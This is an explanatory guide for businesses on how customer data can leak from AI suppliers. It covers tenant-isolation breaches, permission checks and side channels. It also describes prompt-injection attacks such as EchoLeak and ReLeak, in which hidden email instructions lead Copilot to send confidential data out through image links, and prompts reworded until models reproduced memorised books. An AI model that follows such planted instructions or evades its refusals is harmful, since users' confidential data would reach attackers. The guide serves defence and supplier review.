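Engineers sometimes need to see customer data to repair a fault, and the staff who look for abuse read flagged conversations. In a well-run company, an engineer asks for access to one customer's data and gives the support ticket number. A second person approves the request, the access ends automatically after an hour or two, and the system records what the engineer opened. Some suppliers let the customer approve the request; Microsoft offers this for several cloud products as Customer Lockbox. Engineers can usually get emergency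 access when nobody is available to approve a request, and someone should review every use of it afterwards.

A useful question for the supplier is how many people can currently read the customer's prompts without needing approval. A good answer is a number, ideally zero, with a redacted log entry from a real request. It also covers contractors and subprocessors' staff, since engineers at an inference host may be able to read the same prompts. "Access is restricted to authorised personnel" is a poor answer because the supplier can authorise any number of people.

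Outside researchers rarely test this layer because they can't see a supplier's internal approvals and may not deceive its staff without permission. The main evidence comes from audit reports, since an accountant can sample the approvals, and from incidents in which intruders used stolen supplier credentials.

### Programs and keys

Programs make most of the requests inside an AI system, and they identify themselves with keys or tokens. A program can't confirm a login on a phone as a person can, so anyone who copies its key can usually do whatever the program could. Limits on the key contain the damage by restricting what it can open, whether it can change anything, how long it works and which machines can use it.

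Microsoft's AI researchers once got the first two wrong. They published a link on the code-sharing site GitHub so that others could download open-source models, and the link contained an access token. Wiz found that the token exposed over 30,000 internal Teams messages. It gave access to the whole storage account instead of one folder, let the holder change and delete files, and was valid until 2051. A read-only token for the one folder, expiring after a month, would have been enough to share the models.

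AI suppliers also hold keys to their customers' other systems, because assistants and training jobs need to fetch data from them. A flaw at the supplier can therefore expose systems that the supplier doesn't run. When Wiz's researchers broke into SAP AI Core, a service for training and running models, they could read the plain-text keys that customers had stored there for accounts at Amazon, Microsoft and elsewhere.

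The customer should ask the supplier for a list of every key it will hold to the customer's systems, including what each key can do, when it expires, where the supplier keeps it and how to cancel it. The best suppliers avoid permanent keys and, for each job, obtain a new token that expires within the hour. If a permanent key is unavoidable, the customer can at least restrict it to reading a single folder from the supplier's network addresses. The customer should also create a separate key for each supplier, so that it can cancel one without disrupting the others' access.

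### Breaking out of one customer's space

Tenant isolation is harder for an AI host than for many other online services. A customer of a payroll service enters names and salaries, but a customer of an AI hosting platform may upload a model, and some model files can contain programs. The platform then runs one customer's code on machines that also serve others. Wiz's *SAPwned* argues that this makes AI services more susceptible to isolation flaws than other services.

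Wiz's researchers tested the idea by signing up as ordinary customers. On Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, they uploaded a model in a common format that can run code when a machine loads it. Hugging Face scanned such files and marked the dangerous ones, but still ran them because many of its users depended on the format. From the machine that ran their model, the researchers obtained credentials that gave access to other customers' models. In a separate Hugging Face service, they could overwrite other customers' applications in a shared store.

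On Replicate, a service that hosts and runs models, Wiz researchers reached a queue holding many customers' requests. *The risk in malicious AI models* reports that they intercepted a request from another of their own accounts, read both the prompt and the answer, and showed that they could change the answer. An attacker could have done the same to any customer. The flaw therefore threatened model integrity as well as privacy, because customers could have received altered answers even though the model itself was unaltered.

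Replicate's engineers confirmed the flaw and explained how it came about. They had known that some internal traffic needed encryption, but thought the separation between containers gave them time to add it. A container packages a program with everything it needs and walls it off from other programs on the same machine. In *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke admit the team had missed that the customer's container shared a network with a trusted one.

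At SAP, the researchers first got past the controls that limited their network traffic. They then reached storage and management services that required no password, one of which let them take over the whole cluster of machines.

In 2025 Wiz reported a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which many AI hosts use to connect containers to the company's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Because the flaw was in this shared software, it did not depend on any one host's mistakes. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes how a hostile container could take full control of the machine it ran on, along with the data and models of every other customer there. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Wiz demonstrated it only on a test machine, but *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes how Wiz had already used an earlier flaw in the same toolkit against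 two real hosts.

| Product | What the researchers could reach | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (2024) | Other customers' models; a shared store of applications, which they could overwrite | Worked with Wiz on fixes, adopted its scanning tools and had a penetration test check the repairs |
| Replicate (early 2024) | All customers' prompts and answers, which they could also alter | Blocked the route on 2 February 2024; encrypted internal traffic from customers' models by 20 February |
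| SAP AI Core (2024) | Customers' code, training data and cloud credentials; SAP's own software packages | Fixed the first flaw on 16 February 2024 and all of them by 15 May |
| Replicate, through the earlier Nvidia flaw | Prompts and answers in the shared queue again | Worked with Wiz on a fix; Nvidia repaired the toolkit in version 1.16.2 |
| DigitalOcean, through the earlier Nvidia flaw | Models, source code and customers' credentials | Worked with Wiz on a fix; Nvidia repaired the toolkit in version 1.16.2 |
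| Nvidia Container Toolkit (2025) | Everything on the host machine | Published a security bulletin on 15 July 2025 and repaired the toolkit in version 1.17.8 |

A first fix is often incomplete. Twelve days after SAP's first fix, Wiz bypassed it using two new flaws. Replicate encrypted its traffic and removed the network access that the researchers had used, but they later reached the same queue through the earlier Nvidia flaw. A supplier that says it has fixed a published flaw should also be able to say whether anyone tried to break the fix.

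The researchers reported no harm to customers of SAP or Replicate, and Replicate found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw. That finding is reassuring only if Replicate's logs would have recorded such an attack. The scale of the Nvidia problem is also uncertain. The Hacker News (2025) reported Wiz's estimate that the 2025 flaw affected 37% of cloud environments, but the flaw was most dangerous where strangers could run their own containers on shared machines. A company that used the toolkit only for its own software was much less exposed.

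Isolation between customers can fail even when they don't upload code. On 1 May 2025, Asana, which makes project management software, launched a feature that connected its product to outside AI tools. Because of a logic error, one organisation could see another's data. Asana found the error on 4 June and took the feature offline. BeyondMachines reports that about 1,000 customers had used the feature and that there was no sign anyone had exploited the error.

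It can be hard to tell whether a leak has happened. Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*, describes getting what looked like other people's health and personal data from ChatGPT. OpenAI's bug-reporting programme accepted the report, paid $2,000 and marked the flaw as fixed. But language models also invent realistic names and records, as Uzonyi discusses, so a convincing medical record doesn't prove that the patient exists. Only the supplier can settle the question, by checking whether the text matches anything it holds, which is another reason to ask what its logs contain.

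A reviewer should ask what separates the customer from the supplier's other customers. Wiz says containers should not be the only barrier, because a single flaw in shared software can let an attacker through. It recommends adding a stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, which gives each customer a separate operating system. A dedicated machine is stronger than a virtual one but more expensive. The reviewer should also ask what customers still share, such as queues, storage or caches, because the response time of a shared cache can reveal something about other customers' prompts.

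A good answer might be that each customer's model runs in its own virtual machine, every internal service requires a login, and the supplier installed Nvidia's July 2025 update within a week. A general assurance such as "Our platform is multi-tenant and secure" doesn't answer the question.

### What customer-managed keys protect

A customer that controls the encryption keys for its stored data still has to let the machine running the model read that data. For example, the supplier encrypts a contract with a data key, has a key service encrypt that data key with a master key that the customer controls, and stores the encrypted contract and encrypted data key together. To read the contract, the supplier's software must ask the key service to decrypt the data key. The customer can see each request in a log and can refuse them all by withdrawing permission.

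When an employee asks the assistant about the contract, the software makes this request. It gets the data key, decrypts the contract and passes the text to the machine that runs the model, which converts the words into numbers and multiplies them by the model's weights. Encrypted text would produce numbers unrelated to the words, and so an answer unrelated to the contract. An intruder on that machine can therefore read the contract while the model is working on it, no matter who controls the master key. Some processors can shield memory from the rest of the machine, but the customer has to ask for that protection separately.

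The keys would not have helped at Replicate, because the prompts passed through a queue in readable form. They are more useful at the end of a contract, when the customer can withdraw permission and the supplier can no longer read its stored copies, including any it forgot to delete.

Withdrawing permission to use the customer's key makes data unreadable only if that key covers the data. The customer should ask whether it covers embeddings, chat histories, fine-tuned models and logs, and whether subprocessors keep copies under their own keys. Suppliers often hold an unlocked data key in memory for a while to avoid repeated requests, so the customer should also ask how long its data stays readable after it withdraws permission. A good supplier can list each kind of stored data and state that delay.

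### Whose permissions the assistant uses

The safest way for an assistant to open files is with the permissions of the person asking. Some products instead give the assistant its own account that can read everything, or let it use the permissions of whoever set it up. In the second case, if a finance director builds an assistant and shares it with the whole company, it may use the director's files to answer other employees' questions.

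Even an assistant that is meant to respect the asker's permissions can check them too late. Suppose Ines works in personnel and Tom in sales. Both can open the company's price list, but only Ines can open its plan for redundancies. Tom asks the assistant whether any jobs in the Leeds office will change in the spring.

If the system checks permissions before it fetches documents, it searches only the files Tom can open. The model never receives the redundancy plan, so it replies that it found nothing. When Ines asks the same question, the model gets the plan and answers from it.

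If the system filters after the model has written its answer, it searches every document. The redundancy plan is the best match for Tom's request, so the model reads it and writes that Leeds will lose four people in April. The filter then has to recognise that sentence as confidential, though it may not share a single phrase with the plan. If the filter catches it and the assistant replies that it can't discuss the redundancy plan, Tom learns that there is one. Either way, the plan has gone to the model's host on Tom's behalf and may now be in a log of his request.

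Filtering answers still has some use as a second check. If somebody shares a file containing bank details with the whole company by mistake, a permission check would let the details through, but a filter can catch them. Such mistakes matter more once a company has an assistant, because people can get answers from a file without knowing it exists.

Checking first can also go wrong if the system relies on an old copy of the permissions. If Ines moves to sales on Monday and the search index updates its permissions once a night, she can still ask the assistant about the redundancy plan until Tuesday. The customer should ask when the check happens and how long a change takes to reach the assistant. A good answer is that the system checks permissions in the original file store each time a user asks a question, or that changes reach the assistant within a stated number of minutes. The customer should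 also ask whether summaries and saved "memories" made from a file follow that file's permissions.

Before buying an assistant, a customer can easily test whether it follows file permissions. An administrator puts an invented project name in a file that only one account can open, then asks about the project from another account. The administrator then gives the second account access, removes it, and times how long the assistant keeps answering that account's questions about the project.

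### How prompt injection turns permission into a leak

Prompt injection gets past all these checks, because the request comes from somebody entitled to the data. The danger arises when an assistant can read private data, reads text that an attacker could have written, and can send information out. Willison, a programmer who has followed these attacks for years, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An office assistant that can search a mailbox already meets the first two conditions, because anyone can send its user an email.

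EchoLeak was a working prompt injection attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's email, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs showed that an outsider could steal confidential information by emailing hidden instructions to an employee, even if the employee never opened the email. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve the email while searching for relevant material, follow the instructions and put confidential information into a web address. The employee's browser then automatically contacted that address to load a picture, which sent the information to the attacker. Researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything unusual.

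*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) lists the safeguards that failed. A classifier meant to catch injected instructions failed to flag the email. Copilot removed most links to outside websites but missed some link formats. The browser loaded pictures only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch content from anywhere. Copilot could also leave the email out of the sources it showed the employee. The outsider had no access to the company's data and used the employee's access instead.

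Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025 and published it that June. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, as TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reported, and confirmed that no customers had been affected.

The same team, by then part of Cato Networks, has since found three more routes, which Simonovich (2026) disclosed in *ReLeak* on 3 December 2026. All three begin with an unread email but differ in how the data leaves. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that the first used another picture, which Microsoft's Bing service fetched. In the second, Copilot created an Office document or PDF containing a link, and Microsoft's background processing followed it. The third used Copilot's tool for running small programs.

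The second and third would have been especially hard for a customer to notice. SecurityLab (2026), a Russian news site, reports that in tests the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the new document. It also reports that Microsoft's documentation guaranteed no network traffic in or out of programs run by this kind of tool. That guarantee was wrong, but a reviewer who read it in August 2026 would have had no reason to doubt it.

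Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the third on 17 September, the second on 11 November and the first on 15 November, twelve weeks after Cato's final report. It again made the fixes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install and no way to get the fixes sooner. Cato knows of no customer who lost data through these flaws.

Other researchers found more leaks in Copilot during the same year. In June, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described one that could expose emails, meeting details and login codes if the user clicked once. According to SecurityLab, it sent data out in much the same way as ReLeak's picture route, though that route no longer needed the click. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reported another leak, called CoSnitch, which Microsoft has also patched. These findings suggest that Microsoft has been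 closing routes one at a time while new features open others. They don't prove that Copilot is worse than its rivals, because it attracts a lot of attention from researchers.

### Detecting attacks or limiting the assistant

Microsoft's classifier failed to stop EchoLeak, and a year later its defences against injection stopped none of the three ReLeak attacks. Other defences have also failed in controlled tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. In the originally published tests, most of these defences let through almost no attacks. When the researchers let the attacker study each defence and adapt to it, the attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. A supplier's claim that its filter blocks 99% of attacks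 therefore means little unless the testers were trying to get round that particular filter.

Adapting to a defence has also become easier. SecurityLab reports that Cato used AI agents, directed by people, to find the ReLeak flaws. The agents wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted their next attempts.

Detection is difficult because a malicious email can look ordinary. Office emails routinely tell people to collect figures and send them somewhere, and Ravia notes that the instructions in the test email could easily pass for instructions to its human recipient. A filter strict enough to catch every such email would also block much normal work, and an attacker can keep rewording the message until one version passes.

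A limit on what the assistant can do works however an attacker words an email. If the assistant can't open the payroll folder, no email can make it reveal a salary from there. If it can't load outside pictures or contact outside addresses, no attacker can use those routes. Such limits can also have faults, as the supposedly isolated program tool showed. But an engineer can find a fault, fix it and test that it stays fixed, whereas nobody can test a filter against every email that someone might write.

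Debenedetti and colleagues built an assistant around such limits in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model plans the task using only the user's request. A second model reads the emails and web pages but can't use any tools. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks any step that would send it somewhere the rules forbid, so the system's guarantee depends on how good those rules are. The system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, a fairly small drop from the 84% completed by an assistant with no defence.

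Few customers can redesign a product they buy, and they may not have the settings they need to limit it. Ravia believes that no setting available to administrators could have prevented EchoLeak. The customer should therefore ask, before signing, for a list of everything the assistant can read by default and every way it can send data out, including pictures, links, new files, emails and programs it runs. A good supplier lets administrators turn each of these off separately, keeps email from outsiders out of searches that also cover confidential files, and makes the assistant show the user what it will send, and to whom, before it sends anything. It also discloses what happened in the most recent successful attack and how many days the fix took.

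## Experiments on whether customer data can leak from a model or its servers

Even when a supplier limits what an assistant can open, customer data can leak if the model has already learned it, or if outsiders time the supplier's servers or watch its encrypted traffic. Researchers have measured these leaks in experiments where they choose the secret themselves, so they know whether an attack has recovered it.

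### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

Extraction means getting a model to write out text it has memorised. Membership inference is a weaker attack that only determines whether a particular record was in the training set, but it can still cause harm. If a supplier trained a model solely on an HIV clinic's notes, anyone who can show that a man's record was in the training set knows he was a patient there.

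Membership inference works because models tend to give a higher probability to text they trained on than to similar new text. Models also give common phrases a high probability, so attackers often compare the probability with that from a second model that never saw that text. The attack works poorly on large general-purpose models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) found that it barely beat guessing in most tests, partly because such models go through a huge training set only about once. A fine-tuned model may go through a small dataset several times, which makes it an easier target.

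In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages of training text word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The passages included names, phone numbers and email addresses. ChatGPT was harder to attack because it answers a prompt instead of continuing it. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got round this by asking it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a while, it stopped repeating the word and began to output training text.

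### Whole books from commercial models

Commercial models now have more safeguards against reproducing their training data, but Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, still recovered long stretches of copyrighted novels. In August and September 2025, they gave four models the opening words of a book and asked for an exact continuation. If the reply was close enough, they kept asking for more and compared the result with the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not, so the researchers sent variants of the instruction with odd capitals and swapped characters until one worked.

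The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Variants tried | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly. They also tried a novel published after all four models had finished training, and none of the models could continue it. The results are therefore good evidence of memorisation, but they can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. Harry Potter was also one of their most successful attempts, and most of their attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

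GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but it may have memorised more than that. The researchers could extract different text by starting again from the opening of later chapters. Claude stopped refusing once they asked for shorter instalments. Refusals or output filters are therefore weak evidence that a supplier's model can't leak.

The researchers told the four developers about the method in September 2025 and found in December that it still worked on some of the systems. The models are now more than a year old, and a customer's contract is very different from Harry Potter, which probably appears in training data many times. Customers need to know how likely a model is to reproduce text that appeared in its training data once or a few times.

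### How many attempts an attacker needs

Commercial models usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so one prompt can produce many different answers. Suppose a model has probability p of writing out a secret in one attempt. The probability that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a supplier has fine-tuned a model on a company's emails. Given the words "please pay into account number", the model produces the company's real account number once in every 1,000 attempts. After 693 attempts, an attacker has an even chance of having seen the number. After 3,000, the chance is about 95%, because the probability that every attempt fails is 0.999^3000, or about 0.05. The attacker still has to recognise the right answer, but can often check it outside the model, for example by ringing a suspected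 phone number.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, showed that the standard laboratory test can miss text a model has memorized. That test gives the model 50 tokens from a training document, takes the most likely token at each step, and checks whether the result matches the document's next 50 tokens. In one of their examples, the test missed a passage because a single token was wrong. When the same model instead picked each token at random according to its probability, it had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the passage correctly, so an attacker would need about six attempts on average.

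They then tested 10,000 emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose internal mail became public. Pythia, a family of open models, was trained on those emails. The standard test extracted 1.3% of them from the version with 2.8 billion weights, while repeated attempts could extract up to 9.04%. For the version with 12 billion weights, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Luck alone does not explain these results. When Hayes and colleagues repeated the test on emails the smaller model had never seen, it produced almost none of them, even when they allowed for 500,000 attempts at each.

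The standard test can also exaggerate the danger when an attacker has few attempts. With the smaller Pythia model, an attacker would need more than 17 attempts per email to have an even chance at as many emails as the standard test extracted. Limiting requests therefore helps, although an attacker with several accounts may get around the limit. The test can also rank models wrongly. It made Pythia's one-billion-weight version look leakier than the similarly sized GPT-Neo, but GPT-Neo leaked more when both got the same number of attempts.

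A supplier that can see the probability the model gives to each token can run the better test with a single query per passage. It calculates p from those probabilities instead of generating thousands of answers. *PrivacyGuard* (2025) presents a toolkit for privacy audits that includes this measure.

### What makes a record easier to extract

Text that is repeated in the training data is more likely to be extracted. Hayes and colleagues identified phone numbers that appeared several times in Pythia's training data and found that the extraction rate rose with the number of appearances. Company data contains a lot of such repetition. A contract may exist in thirty drafts, and an email signature with a mobile number may appear in thousands of otherwise different messages.

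Larger models also memorise more. The standard test extracted 0.76% of the Enron emails from the Pythia model with one billion weights, about a quarter of the rate for the largest version. Commercial models can be far larger, but they differ in too many other ways for anyone to estimate their rates from this trend.

Fine-tuning can raise p because the dataset is small and training often goes through it several times, so the model sees even a record that appears only once repeatedly. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) shows how to test this effect. The researchers fine-tuned two small open models on Enron emails, with chosen emails repeated different numbers of times. They then gave each model the words before a phone number and checked whether it completed the number exactly.

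A model can also memorise details it never has to write. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model to read patients' notes, which contain their names, and answer only "urgent" or "routine". *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tests for this kind of memorisation by giving the model the exact words that came before a name in the training data and checking whether the name follows. More elaborate prompts generally extracted at least as much, so the simple test gives roughly the minimum leakage. A supplier therefore can't rule out a leak just because its model's normal output contains no personal data.

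A model may complete a common surname correctly without having seen the record, so it can be hard to tell memorisation from guessing. To separate the two, *TRAP* (2026) splits each of its datasets (student essays, medical diagnoses and invented job applications) in half and fine-tunes a separate model on each half. If only the model trained on an applicant's file can complete the applicant's details, memorisation is the likely reason.

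Fine-tuning can also make a model output text from its earlier training. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface, making it less likely to withhold training text. They then extracted pieces of New York Times articles that the model had learned before. If a supplier trains a shared model on several customers' data and then lets customers fine-tune it, one customer could remove the safeguards that protect another's text.

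### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a trained model, and the limit holds whatever attack somebody invents later. Let M be a training procedure that includes some random choices, D a dataset, and D′ the same dataset with one record added or removed. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

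Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

The first parameter, ε (epsilon), limits how much including the record can multiply the probability of any result. The limit is about 7.4 times at ε = 2 and almost 3,000 times at ε = 8. The second parameter, δ (delta), is a small extra allowance that should be far below one divided by the number of records.

Even with a multiplier of 3,000, the guarantee can protect a secret that is hard to guess. For example, if an account number of nine random digits appears in one record, an attacker with 3,000 guesses and a model that was not trained on that record has about a three in a million chance of guessing the number. If the model was trained on the record at ε = 8, the chance is at most 0.9% plus δ. For a yes-or-no secret, such as whether a patient has diabetes, ε = 8 guarantees almost nothing, because the attacker already had a good chance of guessing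 correctly.

The supplier must also say what counts as a record. If it protects each medical note separately, a patient with forty notes has much weaker protection than one with a single note. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas et al., 2023) tested differential privacy that protected individual sentences, and found that attacks could still extract about 3% of the personal details. This is probably partly because the same name can appear in many sentences.

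In the usual method, the trainer caps how much each example can change the weights at each step and then adds random noise. The noise hides rare but useful facts along with the secrets, so the model becomes less accurate. Training also needs more computing power. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights trained this way from the start, with ε no higher than 2. Google said it was about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

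Few buyers would accept such a large loss in a general assistant, and developers of leading commercial models don't normally offer this guarantee. Differential privacy is more realistic for fine-tuning on sensitive records, where the base model has already learned the language. A supplier that says it uses differential privacy should give ε, δ and the definition of a record, since the claim means little without them.

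### Unlearning

Unlearning methods try to remove the effect of particular records after training. Retraining the model without those records is certain to work, but it takes too much computation to do for every request. Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, reduced the computation by splitting the data and training a separate model on each part, so that deleting a record means retraining only one of them. This method suits a supplier with many small models better than one with a single large language model.

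Cheaper methods adjust the finished model to make it less likely to produce the unwanted text. They can lower that probability for the prompts the supplier tests, but they don't guarantee that the text is gone from the model. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. When the researchers compressed the models by storing each weight in four bits, the figure rose to 83%. Inference hosts often compress models to save money, so a supplier would have to test the compressed version it serves.

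A supplier avoids the problem if it keeps each customer's fine-tuning separate and can delete it. Low-rank adaptation, a common method, makes this easier because it leaves the base model unchanged and trains only a small set of additional weights.

### Caches shared between customers

A supplier that never trains on customer data can still leak it while answering requests. If a server caches its work on one prompt, it can start answering sooner when a later prompt begins with the same text. When unrelated users share the cache, one of them can send a prompt, measure the delay and learn whether another user recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

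Caches can share entries between customers when the labels on those entries don't identify the customer. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that common serving software divides a prompt into blocks and computes a label for each from its text and the previous block's label, with nothing to identify the customer. Adding a customer identifier to the first label would change all the later ones, so two customers' entries would no longer match.

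Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters from one account, then used a second account to send prompts whose first 95% was identical, and timed the replies. They compared these times with those for prompts that nobody had sent before. They took 250 timings of each kind and counted a difference only if it would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests. Each test cost less than $10.

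Gu and colleagues found caching at eight providers. Seven of them (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate) shared a cache between unrelated customers. At OpenAI this affected only an embedding model. The OpenAI chat model tested shared its cache only within a customer's organisation, as documented. After the researchers reported the results, at least five providers made changes, which included separating customers' caches and correcting documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model.

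The researchers could use the leak to confirm a prompt they already suspected, but not to recover an unknown prompt word by word. Their accuracy fell to chance for very short prompts. A rival bidder with a leaked forty-page draft contract might be able to check whether somebody had just put the same draft through the model, but probably couldn't discover a salary mentioned in one sentence.

A gateway between customers and a model provider can undo the provider's separation of customer accounts. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. Separate accounts did not share a cache when they called the providers directly. But OpenRouter, a gateway to many models, sent all its users' requests through its own account, so they looked to the provider like requests from a single customer. Fahey found cached text shared between users' requests at all three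 providers. This happened in every test that reported cached text at Groq, but in only 4.8% of requests at OpenAI. The sharing stopped when each user supplied their own key for the provider.

Fahey warns that attackers could use this to reconstruct prompts, but the experiment only detected prompts that Fahey had planted. OpenRouter acknowledged the report, but Fahey does not mention a fix. Any application supplier that sends all its customers' prompts through one account could have the same problem, even if its inference host correctly separates accounts. The customer should ask both the supplier and the host how they divide the cache.

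Separate caches slow the supplier's service somewhat. *CachePrune* (2026) proposes letting customers share the harmless parts of prompts while keeping the sensitive parts separate. This would save computation on standard instructions, but its protection depends on the system recognising what is sensitive. Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user and expect this to keep much of the benefit of caching, because different users rarely send prompts with long identical openings.

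### What encrypted traffic gives away

Encryption hides the words of a reply but not the size of each message or the time between messages. Assistants usually stream a reply, sending it in small pieces as the model writes it, so an observer can record the pattern of sizes and timing without breaking the encryption. That observer might be an internet provider, a government or somebody on the same Wi-Fi network.

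In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues worked out the length of each token from the size of the messages, then used a language model to find sentences that fitted those lengths. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), they reconstructed 27% of responses and identified the topic of 53%. The web company Cloudflare responded by adding random text to each piece of a streamed reply to disguise its length.

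In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) had the easier goal of recognising one chosen topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each 100 times to 28 commercial models. They mixed these with 11,716 ordinary questions and trained programs to tell the two groups apart by message size and timing. On a scale where guessing scores about 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%, the best program scored over 98% for most of the models. It did much worse on Amazon's and Google's models.

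McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. They projected that, for 17 models, an observer could catch at least a fifth of those conversations without a single false alarm. The test used 11,716 ordinary questions, which is too few to establish this. Even if the program had made no mistakes on them, its true rate of false alarms could still be two or three in 10,000, and over nine in ten of the conversations it flagged would then be innocent. McDonald and Bar Or advise caution about the projection, but they also point out that an observer could improve the attack by collecting more data or watching the same person for longer.

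OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to, and some never replied. Random padding reduced the attack's score for one model on Microsoft's servers only from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending tokens in groups or adding fake messages had a similarly small effect on an OpenAI model, although grouping worked much better on most others. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) nevertheless says that padding has weakened the attack on its Azure service so much that it is no longer a practical risk. Because Microsoft was judging its own fix and the remaining score is still high, a customer with very sensitive topics may want an outside test.

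*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found more serious gaps. The researchers examined seven common ways of building an AI application and found full defences in only one. Large developers often padded the traffic of their own chat websites, but companies that built on their models generally did not. The researchers used an application as ordinary customers and recorded the traffic each conversation produced. They could then match a stranger's traffic to the closest recording and have a language model reconstruct the conversation. In medical and legal test applications, they recovered about 70% of the information on average. This measure gives credit for similar meaning, so they did not necessarily recover 70% of the exact words.

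In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) still found such patterns. They recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten small models and identified which of six kinds of prompt a user had sent with 76.7% accuracy, against 17% for guessing. But they ran the models on their own server and used only 60 different prompts, so this doesn't show how well commercial defences work now.

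A customer should ask whether padding covers the connection its staff use, because padding on a developer's own website doesn't protect another company's application. For sensitive work, the customer can also turn off streaming, as Microsoft recommends. The reply then arrives all at once, which reveals much less about its structure, but users have to wait for it.

### Recovering text from embeddings

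*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), by Morris and colleagues, showed that text can often be recovered from its embedding, even though the embedding looks like a meaningless list of numbers. Their program guesses the text, computes the embedding of its guess, and uses the difference between the two embeddings to correct the guess over several rounds. In their best test, it recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. It also recovered full names from clinical notes. Some suppliers therefore make a mistake by storing embeddings with a company that they wouldn't trust with the original documents.

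The attacker needs a copy of the stored embeddings and access to the embedding model that produced them, which anyone can often buy. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the method to newer commercial models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters and up to five rounds of correction. Ignoring differences in capital letters and spacing, they recovered these shares exactly:

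| Embedding model | Health-related requests | General requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base, an older open model | 14.8% | 11.1% |

The health-related texts were requests such as questions about symptoms, not patients' records, and their repetitive wording may have made them easier to recover. A supplier's embeddings may also represent much longer passages, which are probably harder to recover exactly. But an attacker may not need the exact words, because a sentence that differs slightly from "Patient has stage three cancer" but gives the same diagnosis is just as damaging.

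Preparing the attack on the OpenAI model took less than three days on five graphics processors. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents a method that needs no training for each embedding model and still recovers the main meaning of the original text.

Suppliers can add noise to embeddings, but too much noise makes searches worse because they depend on the same information an attacker wants. No update can fully remove the problem. Customers should expect their embeddings to have the same access controls, deletion dates and breach notices as the original documents. By that standard, Notion keeps a partial copy of a deleted page when it retains the page's embeddings for up to 60 days after deletion.

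### Applying laboratory results to a supplier

These experiments measure leakage under conditions that a real attacker may not be able to meet, so their rates are not the probability that a particular supplier will leak a particular document. Hayes and colleagues gave their models the exact words before each passage, which a stranger may not know. Researchers who invert embeddings already have the embeddings, which a real attacker must first steal. A reviewer should therefore find out whether an attacker could meet each experiment's conditions at this supplier.

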